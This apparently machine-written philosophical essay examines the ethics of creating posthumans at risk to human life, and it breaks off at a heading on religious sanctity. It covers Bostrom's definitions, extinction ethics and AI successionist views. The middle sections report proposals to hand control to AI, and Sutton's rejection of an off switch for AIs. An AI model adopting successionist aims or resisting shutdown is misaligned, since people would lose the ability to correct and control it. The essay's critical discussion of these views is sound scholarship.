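# The Ethics of Creating Posthumans at the Risk of Human Life

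## What a posthuman is and how creating one could cost human lives

A posthuman is a being with at least one central capacity, such as healthspan or intelligence, far beyond what any present human can reach unaided. The word covers people whom medicine might keep young for centuries, minds copied from brains into computers, and artificial minds with no human past. Speculation about such beings predates the technology for creating them. The biologist Julian Huxley published an essay called "Transhumanism" in 1957, and a movement under that name took shape in the late 1980s and early 1990s (Ferrando, 2013, *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, Antihumanism, Metahumanism, and New Materialisms*).

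Many enthusiasts want to become posthuman themselves or want posthumans to live alongside humans. Some thinkers believe humanity should create beings that surpass it even if people die as a result or the species ends. In their view, posthumans would be successors that take humanity's place in the world. Succession could happen through killing, declining births or gradual displacement. Complete succession would mean terminal extinction, the end of Homo sapiens, but not final extinction, which would also require that no successors remain.

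Whether creating posthumans could be ethically acceptable depends heavily on what happens to humans. Killing people, or exposing them to a risk of death, raises different objections from letting humanity end without anyone being killed, and humanity need not end at all if humans and posthumans coexist.

### Bostrom's capacity criterion

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, the philosopher Bostrom (2008) suspects that the word "posthuman" causes more confusion than clarity, so he defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general central capacity "greatly exceeding the maximum attainable by any current human being" without new technological means. He lists three such capacities. Healthspan is the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive in mind and body. Cognition includes memory, reasoning and attention, as well as special faculties such as the appreciation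 of music, humour or mathematics. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and other people.

A person who lives 300 years in good health would count as posthuman on healthspan alone. The baseline is the longest healthy life, which is much shorter than the longest life. Jeanne Calment reached 122, but Bostrom points out that she was far less vigorous by then than in her twenties. He uses a baseline of 70, an age that some people already reach in good health, and 300 years is more than four times that. Someone who lived this long need not be cleverer or kinder than other people, and she would presumably still be a member of Homo sapiens, so a world could fill with such people without any extinction.

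An uploaded mind, one transferred from a brain to a computer, is a less obvious case. If the copy thinks exactly as well and as fast as the original and feels the same things, whether it is posthuman depends on its healthspan. Uploads would not age biologically, and their owners could keep back-up copies, so an upload probably qualifies if software can be called "healthy" at all. Bostrom (2003), in *The Transhumanist FAQ*, names "enhanced uploads" among the possible posthumans, which seems the safer description because being made of silicon is not itself a capacity.

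An artificial mind with no human past counts as posthuman if its general intellectual capacities far exceed those of any unaided human. Since one such capacity is enough, a system could be posthuman because of its reasoning and yet be unable to enjoy anything, which matters a great deal for the ethics. Bostrom argues that *some* possible posthuman ways of existing would be very good, and he grants that others would be wretched. So anyone who argues that a being would be better because it is posthuman also needs a premise about what its life is like, or whether it has a life that can go well or badly for it.

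The criterion is imprecise. It does not quantify "greatly", and Bostrom admits that it is hard to say what a posthuman level of emotion would be, since people disagree about which emotional characters are excellent. Other definitions use different thresholds. The 2003 FAQ describes posthumans as beings whose capacities exceed ours so radically that they are "no longer unambiguously human", a test that the 300-year-old might fail if she had changed in no other way. An early mailing-list draft of the transhumanist *FAQ* called a posthuman "a human successor", but the 2003 text says that the word does not imply that there are no humans any more. The 2003 usage is better for ethical purposes because it leaves open whether posthumans would replace anyone.

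### Transhumanism and critical posthumanism

Transhumanism is a movement that aims to use technology to overcome human limits, above all ageing and the limits of intellect. It descends from Enlightenment humanism, and Ferrando reports that it has been called "ultra-humanism". Its official goal, as Bostrom writes in the World Transhumanist Association's FAQ, is to give existing and future humans the option of growing into posthumans. He also writes that transhumanists hold that "people are not disposable".

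Critical posthumanism is a school of thought in the humanities with a confusingly similar name. It examines the idea of the human. *Un Learning to Be Human* (2024) describes it as continuing, and in many respects radicalising, the poststructuralist critique of identity. Rosi Braidotti, one of its best-known philosophers, attacks a humanism that treated "Man" as the unique and highest form of life. Ferrando adds that this ideal historically excluded many people, including women and slaves, and criticises transhumanists for speaking of "the human" as though everyone had always counted as human.

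The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles wrote one of the school's founding books, *How We Became Posthuman* (1999). She starts from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge at a terminal tries to tell a machine from a person by their typed replies. She argues that the judge, whose will and perception are now part of a circuit with the machine, has "already become posthuman". No one in the test has gained any superhuman capacity. In the FAQ, Bostrom calls this usage a confusion or corruption of the word's original meaning, and insists that making a posthuman takes radical changes to brains and bodies. There is little to settle between the two camps, since they are using one word for two different subjects.

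Critical posthumanists want to "decentre" humanity, but this does not mean they support succession. In the interview *When We Became Posthuman*, Hayles told Damiani (2025) that belief in the superiority of human cognition has helped to drive the ecological crisis, and she proposed seeing humans as living in symbiosis with other organisms and with artificial systems. Ferrando says more explicitly that human primacy should not be replaced by another primacy, such as that of machines. The question of whether to create posthumans at the risk of human life belongs to neither critical posthumanism nor transhumanism. It concerns the beings transhumanists describe, and how much loss of human life, if any, creating them could justify.

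### Biological enhancement, uploading and artificial minds

Biological enhancement alters a human organism through genetic engineering, drugs, anti-ageing therapies or neural implants. Walker (2008), in *Cognitive Enhancement and the Identity Objection*, argued that scientists could already attempt it in two ways. The first was to implant fetal neurons into the neocortex of a healthy adult. Surgeons had already grafted fetal tissue into a deeper part of the brain in seven patients with Huntington's disease. One patient died of an unrelated cause after 18 months, and an autopsy found that the graft had integrated without signs of rejection. The second was to alter the genes that govern brain growth in a human zygote, as experimenters had done in frogs to produce embryos with abnormally large brains. Walker did not claim that either would work. A graft that repairs a damaged brain is weak evidence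 that a graft would improve a healthy one, and a larger brain might work less well.

According to the FAQ, uploading would begin with a scan detailed enough to map the connections among some 100 billion neurons, and probably also the strength and stability of each synapse. Neuroscientists would have to supply a working model of every type of neuron so that a computer could calculate how the network behaves. The resulting mind would run on a powerful computer and have a robotic or simulated body. Destructive uploading uses a scan that takes the brain apart, slice by slice or atom by atom. A non-destructive scan would leave the original person alive alongside the copy. In a third method, surgeons would replace neurons with artificial parts one at a time until nothing biological was left.

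Hayles objects to the picture of mind behind uploading. She traces it to a definition of information as separate from whatever carries it, which made it easy to imagine a person as a pattern that could move from one body to another. She holds that the character of thought depends on the body that does the thinking. If so, even a faithful scan might leave out much of what matters. The FAQ answers that an upload could have a simulated body with the same sensations. That addresses the worry that an upload's experience would be impoverished better than the worry that a pattern might not be enough for a mind.

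Engineers build artificial minds without starting from a particular brain. In one much-discussed scenario, the first system helps design a more capable one, which designs the next even faster, until the result far surpasses the engineers. Such a mind has nobody's memories or attachments unless its builders put them there, so any regard it has for humans must come from its design and training.

### Becoming a posthuman and creating one

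Becoming a posthuman differs from creating one in who bears the risk and who gets the benefit. An adult who becomes a posthuman by taking a drug that stops ageing bears the risk and gets the benefit, and she can decide for herself. When a laboratory creates a posthuman by building an artificial mind, the good life, if there is one, goes to a being that did not exist before, while the danger may fall on people who gain nothing.

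Biological enhancement could be attempted on adults or on zygotes. Walker compares the choice to a drug trial. Most people accept that healthy adults may volunteer to test a new antibiotic at some risk to themselves, but are far less willing to let parents enrol a healthy child. He concludes that, other things being equal, experiments in making posthumans should begin with consenting adults rather than with zygotes that grow into children who had no say.

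According to an old argument, the distinction is an illusion. Aristotle remarked that you cannot wish, for your friend's sake, that he become a god, because your friend would then no longer exist. Walker applies the same reasoning to posthumans. On this view, a volunteer who asks for radical enhancement is asking to die and to have a new person made out of her, and that new person has consented to nothing. Bostrom similarly argues that although Joseph Haydn may have had a better life than Joe Bloggs, turning Bloggs into Haydn would do Bloggs no good if it wiped out his memories, goals and personality.

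Walker and Bostrom both think the difficulty has an answer. Walker appeals to gradualism. A child survives the change into an adult because it is slow, and a human might survive the change into a posthuman in the same way. Bostrom adds that the case is stronger if the person chooses each step freely, keeps her old capacities alongside the new ones, and retains her memories and many of her relationships. This seems convincing for a slow extension of healthspan, but much less so for destructive uploading, where philosophers still dispute whether the person survives.

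### Distinctions for judging the deaths

Well-being is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Bostrom contrasts a person who dies at 15 of a painful illness, after a life of poverty and isolation, with one who has 80 years of friendship and achievement. The second life clearly contains more well-being.

A being has moral status if its interests or rights count for its own sake, and this status does not depend on its well-being. Murdering the 15-year-old would have been no less a crime than murdering the other. Bostrom assumes for his argument that human and posthuman persons would also have equal moral status, so posthumans would not matter more just because they would live better.

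Moral philosophers also distinguish doing harm from allowing it. A man who holds a swimmer's head under water does harm, while a man who watches from the bank and doesn't throw the swimmer a rope allows it. Many people think the first man acts worse, even though the swimmer dies either way. Others think that a bystander who could have saved a life without any sacrifice is also at fault.

Intending a death also differs from foreseeing one. A surgeon who runs a trial knowing that perhaps one volunteer in a hundred will die foresees a death but would be glad to avoid it. But if a surgeon kills a patient for tissue to use in the trial, the plan requires the death. People who think intention matters will condemn the second surgeon even if the tissue saves more people than the trial does.

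The last contrast is between judging acts by their outcomes and judging them by rights. In the 2003 FAQ, Bostrom put deaths worldwide at about 150,000 a day and on this basis equated a week's delay in life extension with a million avoidable premature deaths. Suppose that a lethal experiment on ten unwilling prisoners would bring a cure for ageing forward by one week. (The FAQ does not recommend this, and its insistence on autonomy rules it out.) If only outcomes count, the experiment is justified on these figures, because it would prevent far more deaths than it caused. If the prisoners have a right not to be killed for the benefit of others, the figures alone do not settle whether the experiment is permissible, though some defenders of rights allow that a right can be overridden when enough lives are at stake.

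### Five ways in which human lives come to be at stake

In his 2008 case for posthumanity, Bostrom deliberately leaves out the dangers. He sorts objections into five levels, from "it can't be done" to "we couldn't benefit", and does not address the level on risk and cost or the one on harm to society. His conclusion that posthuman life could be very good therefore does not depend on who might die to bring it about.

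The most familiar danger is harm to experimental subjects, the first people to receive a graft or an altered gene. Researchers foresee deaths but do not intend them, and when the subjects are adult volunteers, the experiments resemble risky medicine more than killing. Experiments on children and zygotes are different, for the reasons Walker gives. Destructive uploading is also different because it deliberately destroys a living brain. If the upload is a new person, the procedure is certain to kill the original person, though with that person's consent.

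Accidents and loss of control endanger people who never agreed to the risk. Bostrom warns in the FAQ that a superintelligence with goals "amounting to indifference or hostility to human welfare" could cause human extinction. The builders of such a machine would neither want nor expect these deaths, but they would be exposing others to the risk. Bostrom argues that before running the program, they should have to make a strong case that launching it would be safer than the alternatives. He also thought it too optimistic to put the chance of an existential disaster before humanity becomes posthuman below 20 per cent. He acknowledges that this figure is subjective, and it also covers nuclear and biological war, so it is not an estimate of the danger from posthumans alone.

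Conflict between humans and posthumans would involve intentional killing. The FAQ plays down this prospect. Bostrom observes that the tallest 90 per cent of the population could already band together and enslave or kill the shortest tenth, but they do not because laws and institutions hold a varied society together. He also expects a continuum of differently enhanced people rather than two hostile camps. The analogy is reassuring about modest enhancement, but much less so about beings that no human institution could restrain. Bostrom treats separately the case of a single being, or a small group, able to take over the planet.

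Competition for resources could kill people even without violence. Uploads could reproduce by copying themselves, and one that doubled its numbers every day would have more than eight billion copies after 33 days. Settling space would not solve the problem permanently, because nothing travels faster than light. The resources within a civilisation's reach can therefore grow at most in proportion to t³, the cube of the time elapsed, whereas an unchecked population grows like eᵗ. Since t³/eᵗ tends to zero, average income eventually falls to subsistence. Biological humans, who need food and land, might die out well before then. It is hard to say whether anyone would have killed them. Posthumans who seized the farmland would have done harm, but those who bought it at a fair auction and then watched the former tenants starve could claim that they had only allowed the deaths. The strength of that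 excuse depends on how they got their wealth and what they owed the tenants.

A planned end to human births would involve no killing if people chose it freely and someone, perhaps the successors, looked after the last generation in old age. Humanity would end after everyone alive had lived a full life. Bostrom's principle that people are not disposable does not obviously forbid this, because he applies it to letting "existing people die" in order to replace them, and here nobody dies early. A state that sterilised its citizens by force would gravely wrong them even if it killed no one, and the FAQ condemns the compulsory sterilisations of the old eugenics movement. Humanity could also dwindle without anyone intending its end, since, as Bostrom noted in 2003, couples in technologically advanced countries often have fewer children than replacement requires.

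## Replacing humanity, handing over control and living alongside successors

Posthumans could exist without replacing humans. A 300-year-old posthuman does not take anyone's place, and neither does a highly intelligent machine that designs drugs for human patients. Successors could take over roughly two roles. Humans make the decisions that shape the planet's future and, like other animals, have the experiences that make it matter what happens here. Artificial minds could take over the decisions while humans went on living, or humans could die out and leave both roles to artificial minds.

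People who argue about succession often have different cases in mind. One person may picture a massacre, and another a well-run country with a machine as its president.

### How the species ends and what is left afterwards

The terms "terminal extinction" and "final extinction" come from the philosopher Émile P. Torres. They differ in whether Homo sapiens leaves successors. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, also distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which the species disappears, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. The distinction resembles the one between dying and being dead. Someone can dread a painful death without minding the thought of no longer existing.

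Successors could replace humanity in very different ways and leave the world in the same state. Suppose a machine kills eight billion people in a week, and its copies then flourish for a million years. Or suppose people stop having children, and artificial companions look after the last of them, then flourish for just as long. Both are terminal extinctions but not final ones, because humanity leaves successors. Almost everyone would condemn the massacre, because they accept what Torres calls the consensus view, that extinction is bad at least insofar as it causes suffering or involuntary early death. There is much more disagreement about whether the childless case is bad.

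Torres sorts the disagreement into three positions. Equivalence theorists hold that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early death it involves, so it need not be bad if everyone freely chose not to have children. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. She argues that present people could not reasonably reject a principle permitting extinction if it had no involuntary bad effects on them. Further-loss theorists think that Being Extinct is itself bad too. Derek Parfit held that the difference between 99 per cent and 100 per cent of humanity dying is far greater than the difference between peace and 99 per cent dying, because the last deaths also take away everything good that later generations would have had. Pro-extinctionists believe that Being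 Extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though nearly all of them reject killing as a way to bring it about. Torres is, with some qualifications, an equivalence theorist.

All three views could produce the same graph of badness against deaths until the last person dies. The line then levels off for the equivalence theorist, jumps for the further-loss theorist and drops for the pro-extinctionist.

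Successors complicate the further-loss position because they might replace some of what would be lost if humanity ended. For example, they could finish developing a complete theory of the universe, which some further-loss theorists count among humanity's unfinished projects. Depending on what they were like, they might also continue the things Samuel Scheffler fears losing, such as graceful dancing, intimate friendship and hilarious jokes.

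Some definitions of "humanity" include possible successors, which can obscure the question of whether they would be an adequate substitute for Homo sapiens. Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include an artificial superintelligence. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for Homo sapiens and for any descendants of at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. On either definition, a machine that itself qualified could kill every member of our species without causing "human extinction". Torres observes that this would still be a horrible catastrophe, but one more like genocide than omnicide, the murder of everyone. Two people can therefore agree that humanity must not go extinct while one works to replace Homo sapiens and the other finds that repugnant. Using "humanity" to mean only Homo sapiens is clearer here because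 it leaves the question about successors open.

### Succession in control and succession in experience

Succession in control happens when artificial minds, acting on their own judgement, steer the future instead of humans. Succession in experience happens when artificial minds become the only beings for whom life can go well or badly. A supporter of succession in control might only want to replace today's bureaucracies with new institutions run by machines that nobody can bribe. A more radical supporter thinks humans should not make any decisions, even about their own lives.

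Humanity could be replaced without handing over control, or hand over control without being replaced. Humans could live on as comfortable dependants of machines that decided everything. The last human generation could also write a constitution, build artificial minds that obeyed it and then die out, so that the machines went on following human decisions after humans were gone. If the machines that took control felt nothing, and humans and other animals died out, nobody would be left to experience anything.

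An argument for one kind of succession may not support the other. If machines would govern more wisely than politicians, that is a reason to let them govern people but not to replace people. The philosopher Derek Shiller bases his case for replacement on the claim that artificial minds would have happier lives, but this does not show that they should rule the humans who remain. The two kinds of succession also put human life at risk in different ways. Succession in control need not kill anyone, though it would leave people dependent on the machines' decisions. Succession in experience requires Homo sapiens to die out, though this could happen through declining births.

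### Handing over decisions for the sake of humans

The writer Scott Alexander has complained on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that some critics of succession lump two ideas together. He completely rejects what he calls "true successionism", the view that AIs should take over, "killing humans or steamrolling over their interests". He finds "handoverism" plausible. This is the view that humans should put their own interests first but that aligned AIs in positions of control might serve those interests well. (An aligned AI is one whose goals fit those of the people it is meant to serve.)

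Alexander's general argument starts from the liberal view that the state is a service provider, supplying public order, coordination and redistribution so that individuals can pursue their own goals. If robots collected rubbish more safely and cleanly than people, we would let them do it. A president is supposed to be a public servant too, so he asks why that job alone should be reserved for humans. One obvious difference is that a president commands an army.

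Alexander's most modest proposal concerns the army. Would-be tyrants in a democracy need workers to run the economy and soldiers to hold the streets, and both groups can refuse. Once AI replaces them, nobody is left to refuse. If military AIs obey the president, the president can stage a coup, and if they need orders from several senior officials, those officials can conspire. Voters could in principle approve every order with private cryptographic keys, but Alexander doubts that any country would do this. He concludes that the AI soldiers should be loyal to democracy itself and not to any person or group. He calls this "Kemalist AI", presumably after the Turkish army's former role as guardian of Atatürk's republic. He acknowledges that this already hands over control, though he thinks it differs from relying on human soldiers, as we do now, mainly in being more final.

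A bolder proposal is to elect an AI as president. Alexander imagines an American election in which four human politicians face a perfectly aligned "Claude 10", a future version of Anthropic's AI model. It cannot lie, has no wants of its own, and consults wiser people where its judgement is weak. Its policies are also closer to the voter's own views than any other candidate's are. He argues that voters who don't need a president to resemble them have little reason to reject it.

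The argument depends heavily on the stipulation that Claude 10 is perfectly aligned, which no real voter could check. Alexander's account of tyranny also counts against him. Citizens who came to regret electing the machine could not rely on a strike or a mutiny, because machines would be the workers and soldiers. He can fairly reply that citizens would be just as helpless against a human president with obedient machines. If humans are going to lose their old means of resistance anyway, it may be safer for the soldiers to have good values than good orders, though an error in those values might then be impossible to correct.

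In a third proposal, everyone has an artificial representative. You would train it on your political views, perhaps by writing essays or by naming a favourite pundit and your few disagreements with him. It would then vote as you would if you were smarter, better informed and willing to spend thousands of hours negotiating. You could override it at any time. The aim is to avoid both corrupt representatives and badly informed voters. Alexander illustrates the danger of direct votes with a Californian "End Homelessness Act" that gives one cent to the homeless and ten billion dollars to an interest group. This is the most attractive of the three proposals, because its authority comes from each citizen's own judgement. However, a voter who cannot follow her representative's reasoning will find it hard to tell whether it has improved her opinions or replaced them with different ones.

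Handover and succession differ partly in purpose. Supporters of a handover want it because they think it would be good for humans, and their case fails if they are wrong. But if the machines stop caring about human interests and nobody can remove them, the handover becomes succession in control, even though the people who put them there did not intend this.

### Who has proposed succession, and what they expect to happen to humans

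The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the classic statement of this idea in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected machines to become as complex as humans within a century and then to surpass everything we know. In the prologue he foresees a world in which the human race has been "swept away by the tide of cultural change" and "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Humans would benefit from the machines' labour for a while and then, like aged parents, "silently fade away". Moravec accepts the disappearance of the species without calling for anyone's death, but "fade away" could mean that people stop having children or that they can no longer afford food.

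Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on machine learning, argued in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession" that "we should not resist succession, but embrace and prepare for it." He treats succession as both inevitable and good, but these are separate claims, since a patient can prepare for an inevitable death without thinking it good.

Sutton has been unusually open about extinction. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he said that biological extinction is "not the point", because our understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans". Yoshua Bengio, another leading computer scientist, told the magazine that people with such aims were "playing dice with humanity's future" and that he thought this should be a crime. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton compared AIs to children and asked whether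 a parent would want a button to switch off a child who did the wrong thing. When the interviewer then asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton began his reply, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA."

He is not asking for anyone to be killed, but his remark about DNA doesn't explain why killing people would be acceptable. Killing them could be wrong because they have lives of their own, even if their DNA had no special value. The comparison with children doesn't explain it either. Most parents would not want an off switch for an adult daughter, but they would want the police to stop her if she tried to murder someone. The economist Robin Hanson also likens AIs to descendants, though he uses the comparison mainly to discuss how much we should favour our own kind.

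According to the physicist Max Tegmark, Google's co-founder Larry Page argued at a birthday party for Elon Musk in 2015 that digital life was "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* repeats the story, but it rests on Tegmark's recollection, and Page has not set out this position in print. The remark does not indicate whether Page expected humans to die.

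Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is an online movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon helped found in 2022 under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. Its early manifesto describes a thermodynamic tendency towards civilisations that capture and use ever more energy, and urges people to speed this up. The movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", so its founders would accept non-biological successors. The manifesto doesn't call for human deaths, but it doesn't explain what would happen to people whom faster growth left behind. Many who use the label simply want rapid progress for human benefit. Even if the physical tendency is real, it doesn't show that successors would be good, because an outcome can be physically likely without being desirable.

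Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, has given the most explicit account of what a successor should be like. According to a WIRED article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he believes the goal of advanced AI should be a "worthy successor", a mind so powerful and wise that you would "gladly prefer" that it, and not humanity, decide where life goes from here. The two traits he most wants in a successor are consciousness and what he calls autopoiesis, the capacity to keep developing and to bring new powers and kinds of value into the world. His definition concerns control and leaves open whether any humans remain. It also depends on what "you" would prefer, which gives no guidance about people who would prefer no successor.

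In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, Alexander considered consciousness, as Faggella does, but also wanted successors to be clearly distinct individuals and to care about art, science and philosophy. He observed that some curiosity would come with almost any goal. Even a machine that wanted only paperclips would study physics to make more of them, but it would have no such reason to take up music. A being could therefore be very good at expanding its powers and still lack much of what people value in human life.

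Faggella has held symposia on the subject, including one in San Francisco that about 100 people attended. He told WIRED that it was "very much focused on posthuman transition" and not on an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that "eternally serves as a tool for humanity". Tangermann, in *Perchance to Dream*, quotes Faggella as saying that people at the big AI laboratories know that AGI "is likely to end humanity" but don't talk about it. Faggella has also said that he does not advocate humanity's destruction and would rather slow AI development than rush it. He thinks that if something is going to replace us, we should make sure that it deserves to.

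Not all of his guests agree. At an invitation-only symposium in September 2025, the former congressman Brad Carson protested that he wanted AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing". Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) opens with this scene and calls for a new humanism to oppose the successionists.

None of these people seeks human deaths, though some give the possibility more thought than others. None goes as far as the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who predicted that a war over godlike machines would kill billions and still leaned towards building them.

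Such views seem to be rare. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism, says that few people hold them but that those who do occupy "stations of great influence". In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit suggests why the idea appeals to people who build AI. They may feel torn between believing that their work is dangerous and wanting to see themselves as its heroes, and a story in which the machines are our rightful heirs removes that tension. Kulveit adds that people more commonly remove it in other ways, such as deciding that the risk is low or that it is better for the good guys to build AI first. His explanation is a reason to examine the arguments carefully, but it can't show that they are mistaken, because people sometimes have self-serving reasons for believing things that are true.

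### Hard cases

Suppose humans live on in good health but machines make the decisions. If machines rule because people voted for them and can still vote them out, this is a handover, and people still decide something important. If people can no longer take back their authority, succession in control has happened, even if the machines treat people well. This might happen without a coup or even a decision. Firms and governments could replace one human manager after another, each for sensible reasons and without violating anyone's rights, until no human had any influence left. Nobody need die, so any objection must be about the loss of self-government or the danger of depending on rulers nobody can remove.

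If everyone uploads willingly, Homo sapiens comes to an end, so this is terminal extinction. Whether it is also replacement depends on whether people survive uploading. If they do, humanity has changed form without being replaced. If they don't, billions of people have agreed to their own deaths, perhaps under a false impression of what the procedure does. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2017 that humans could be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or could work out a successful merger with machines. For him, merging is a way to avoid succession. According to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, uploads would differ so much from biological humans that we would class them as a new species, and the boundaries between individuals might dissolve. Uploads could be a new species and still be the same people, just as a caterpillar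 becomes a butterfly without being replaced. It is harder to see how anyone could survive the loss of all boundaries between people. The Nation also raises the question of who would own the computers, which matters because an owner could switch off the uploads running on them.

Replacing humanity gradually is also difficult to justify. In *why i am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery rejects the idea that we should choose AI successors because they would be better than us, though she thinks it would make sense to build a worthy one if extinction were nearly inevitable. Some people have argued to her that anyone who approves of apes having evolved into humans should also approve of an accurate but much faster simulation of such a process. The comparison gives some support to gradual change by descent, but much less to building an unrelated mind and letting it replace us.

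Births might also fall to zero by choice. This would be final extinction if there were no successors, but succession without killing if successors inherited the Earth. Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone to stop having children, so that the species disappears over about 120 years. An equivalence theorist would presumably have no objection if the machine used good arguments, but would if it used manipulation, because that would deprive people of the choice. Further-loss theorists can object even to a free choice. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes", though those who think total happiness is what matters might not consider it a crime if happy successors took over.

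Humanity could end by free choice only if the choice were close to unanimous. It could die out while some people were still having children, if fertility stayed below replacement or too few people were left. Torres gives estimates of the minimum viable population ranging from 150 to 40,000. Even 40,000 is only about one in 200,000 of the people alive today, so a single town of determined parents, whose descendants felt as they did, might keep the species going. Anyone set on completing the succession would have to persuade that town, leave it alone or force it to stop, and force would make the extinction involuntary for the people who objected. The last generation could also suffer. David Benatar, who thinks it wrong to have children, allows that a few more births might be justified to spare the final humans a miserable end. That reason would be weaker if successors were willing to look after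 them.

Finally, suppose that successors run the world and keep a million humans in comfort. Humans are not extinct, but they have lost most of their place in the world, so the succession is partial. How bad this is depends first on what happened to everyone else. If the successors killed them, the crime is almost as large as omnicide, but if the population shrank through people's free choices, the successors have killed nobody. By Parfit's reasoning, the survival of a million people is very important because they could begin a long human future. But most of that future is lost if the successors never let them grow in number or leave. Toby Ord therefore counts extinction as only one type of existential catastrophe. The million would be living alongside their successors, rather than merely being kept by them, only if they could refuse what the successors arranged for them and enforce their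 refusal.

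## What it means to say that human life has intrinsic value

Some people reject the creation of posthumans, regardless of how it would happen, because they hold that human life has intrinsic value, meaning value in itself and not for what it brings about. Wesley J. Smith, a senior fellow at the Discovery Institute, took this position in an article for the CBC Network after attending a Stanford conference on human enhancement. He called transhumanism dangerous because it "explicitly and fervently rejects the intrinsic and equal value of all human life". He was alarmed by the transhumanist James Hughes's proposal to give full rights only to self-aware beings, which he argued would leave infants and people with profound brain injuries unprotected. He was not worried about posthumans replacing humans, because he thought a posthuman species would almost surely never exist.

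The phrase is also popular outside this debate. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books wrote that a great many people might well use it to explain why abortion and euthanasia trouble them. But it can express at least four different claims, and whether anyone may risk human lives to create posthumans depends on which of them is true.

### The argument from intrinsic value

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

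1. Each human life has intrinsic value.
2. It is wrong to endanger something that has intrinsic value in order to produce value elsewhere.
3. Creating posthumans would endanger human lives.
4. Therefore, creating posthumans is wrong.

Few people would deny that each human life has intrinsic value. Whether creating posthumans would endanger human lives depends on the project. A trial of an anti-ageing drug endangers its volunteers, while an uncontrolled superintelligence might endanger everyone.

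Most of the difficulty lies in the ban on endangering, which is far too strong as it stands. When city officials commission a concert hall, they know that a builder might fall from the scaffolding, but they go ahead for the sake of the music, and hardly anyone thinks this wrong. A defender of the argument could limit the ban to grave risks, or to risks that people have not accepted. Theories of acceptable risk are attempts to define that limit.

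Intrinsic value alone does not seem to rule out grave risks to human life. Pleasure has intrinsic value on most accounts, yet people often give up one pleasure for a greater one. If human life can't be traded in this way, it must have a special kind of value.

### Moore and the balance of goods

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore proposed testing for intrinsic value by asking whether a thing's existence would still be good if nothing else existed. He asked readers to compare two worlds that nobody would ever see, one with mountains, rivers and sunsets and the other a heap of filth, and he thought it better for the beautiful one to exist.

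Value of this kind comes in amounts. Two good things are usually better than one, and a large enough gain can outweigh a loss. (They are only usually better because Moore also held that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts.)

Human life may not have intrinsic value. Moore thought that the greatest goods by far were states of consciousness, above all affection between people and the enjoyment of beautiful things. A life spent entirely in a coma would contain neither. If Moore is right, human life matters mainly because it makes such experiences possible. A posthuman who could love her friends and enjoy music would have them too, perhaps to a greater degree.

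Moore (1903), in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, the fifth chapter of the same book, argues that murder is generally wrong because of its effects. Where murder is common, fear takes up time that people could put to better use. He admits that this reasoning holds only if most of the human race will go on living whatever any one murderer does. If everyone took up murder and the species quickly died out, we could show that the result was bad only by refuting pessimism, the view that human life is on the whole an evil. Moore thought nobody had ever conclusively proved or refuted pessimism, so he concluded that nobody could prove universal murder would be bad.

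Moore considered this harmless in practice because people want to live and "there is in any case no hope of exterminating the race". That was a fair assumption in 1903, but a project to replace humanity might make it false. Optimists about human life would then have to ask whether the successors' lives contained enough additional good to make up for everything lost, including the lives cut short. Moore gives no reason to refuse the trade if they did. Intrinsic value in his sense therefore supports a strong presumption against endangering people, but one that gives way when the stakes are high enough. The presumption may still count against particular projects, since a project that risks eight billion lives has to promise a great deal of good to justify the risk.

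### Kant's dignity

Immanuel Kant wrote in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that everything has either a price or a dignity. A thing has a price if something equivalent can replace it, as another umbrella can replace a lost one. Persons have dignity, which has no equivalent, because they can set their own ends and govern themselves by moral law. Kant concluded that nobody may ever treat a person merely as a means.

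Kant's principle that people must never be used merely as means supports the argument from intrinsic value in a way that Moore's account does not, because it rules out killing someone to produce something of greater value. If a laboratory killed ten unwilling prisoners to perfect a cure for ageing, it would be using them merely as means, however many people the cure saved. Nor would a thousand brilliant posthumans compensate for one human killed to make them. The principle also implies that killing one person to save five would be wrong, and many people who feel sure about the posthumans are less sure about this case.

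Endangering people is harder to judge than killing them. An adult who joins a risky trial because she shares its aim is not a mere means to it. Kant seems to have been unsure how far people may risk their own lives. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he asks whether a man may have himself inoculated against smallpox to preserve his life, even though the inoculation could kill him, and leaves the question open. The first person to try a radical anti-ageing treatment would be in much the same position.

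A Kantian has a clearer objection to a laboratory that puts the public at risk of a lethal accident without asking them, because it treats their possible deaths as an acceptable part of its project. But dignity cannot make every risk to others wrong, because then even ordinary driving would be wrong.

Kant ascribed dignity to rational beings as such, and he did not think that humans were necessarily the only ones. Posthumans who could reason and act on moral principles would therefore have dignity too. But this gives nobody a duty to create them, because dignity calls for respect towards persons who exist. On the usual reading of Kant, it is not a quantity that we should increase by making more persons.

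### The religious sanctity of life

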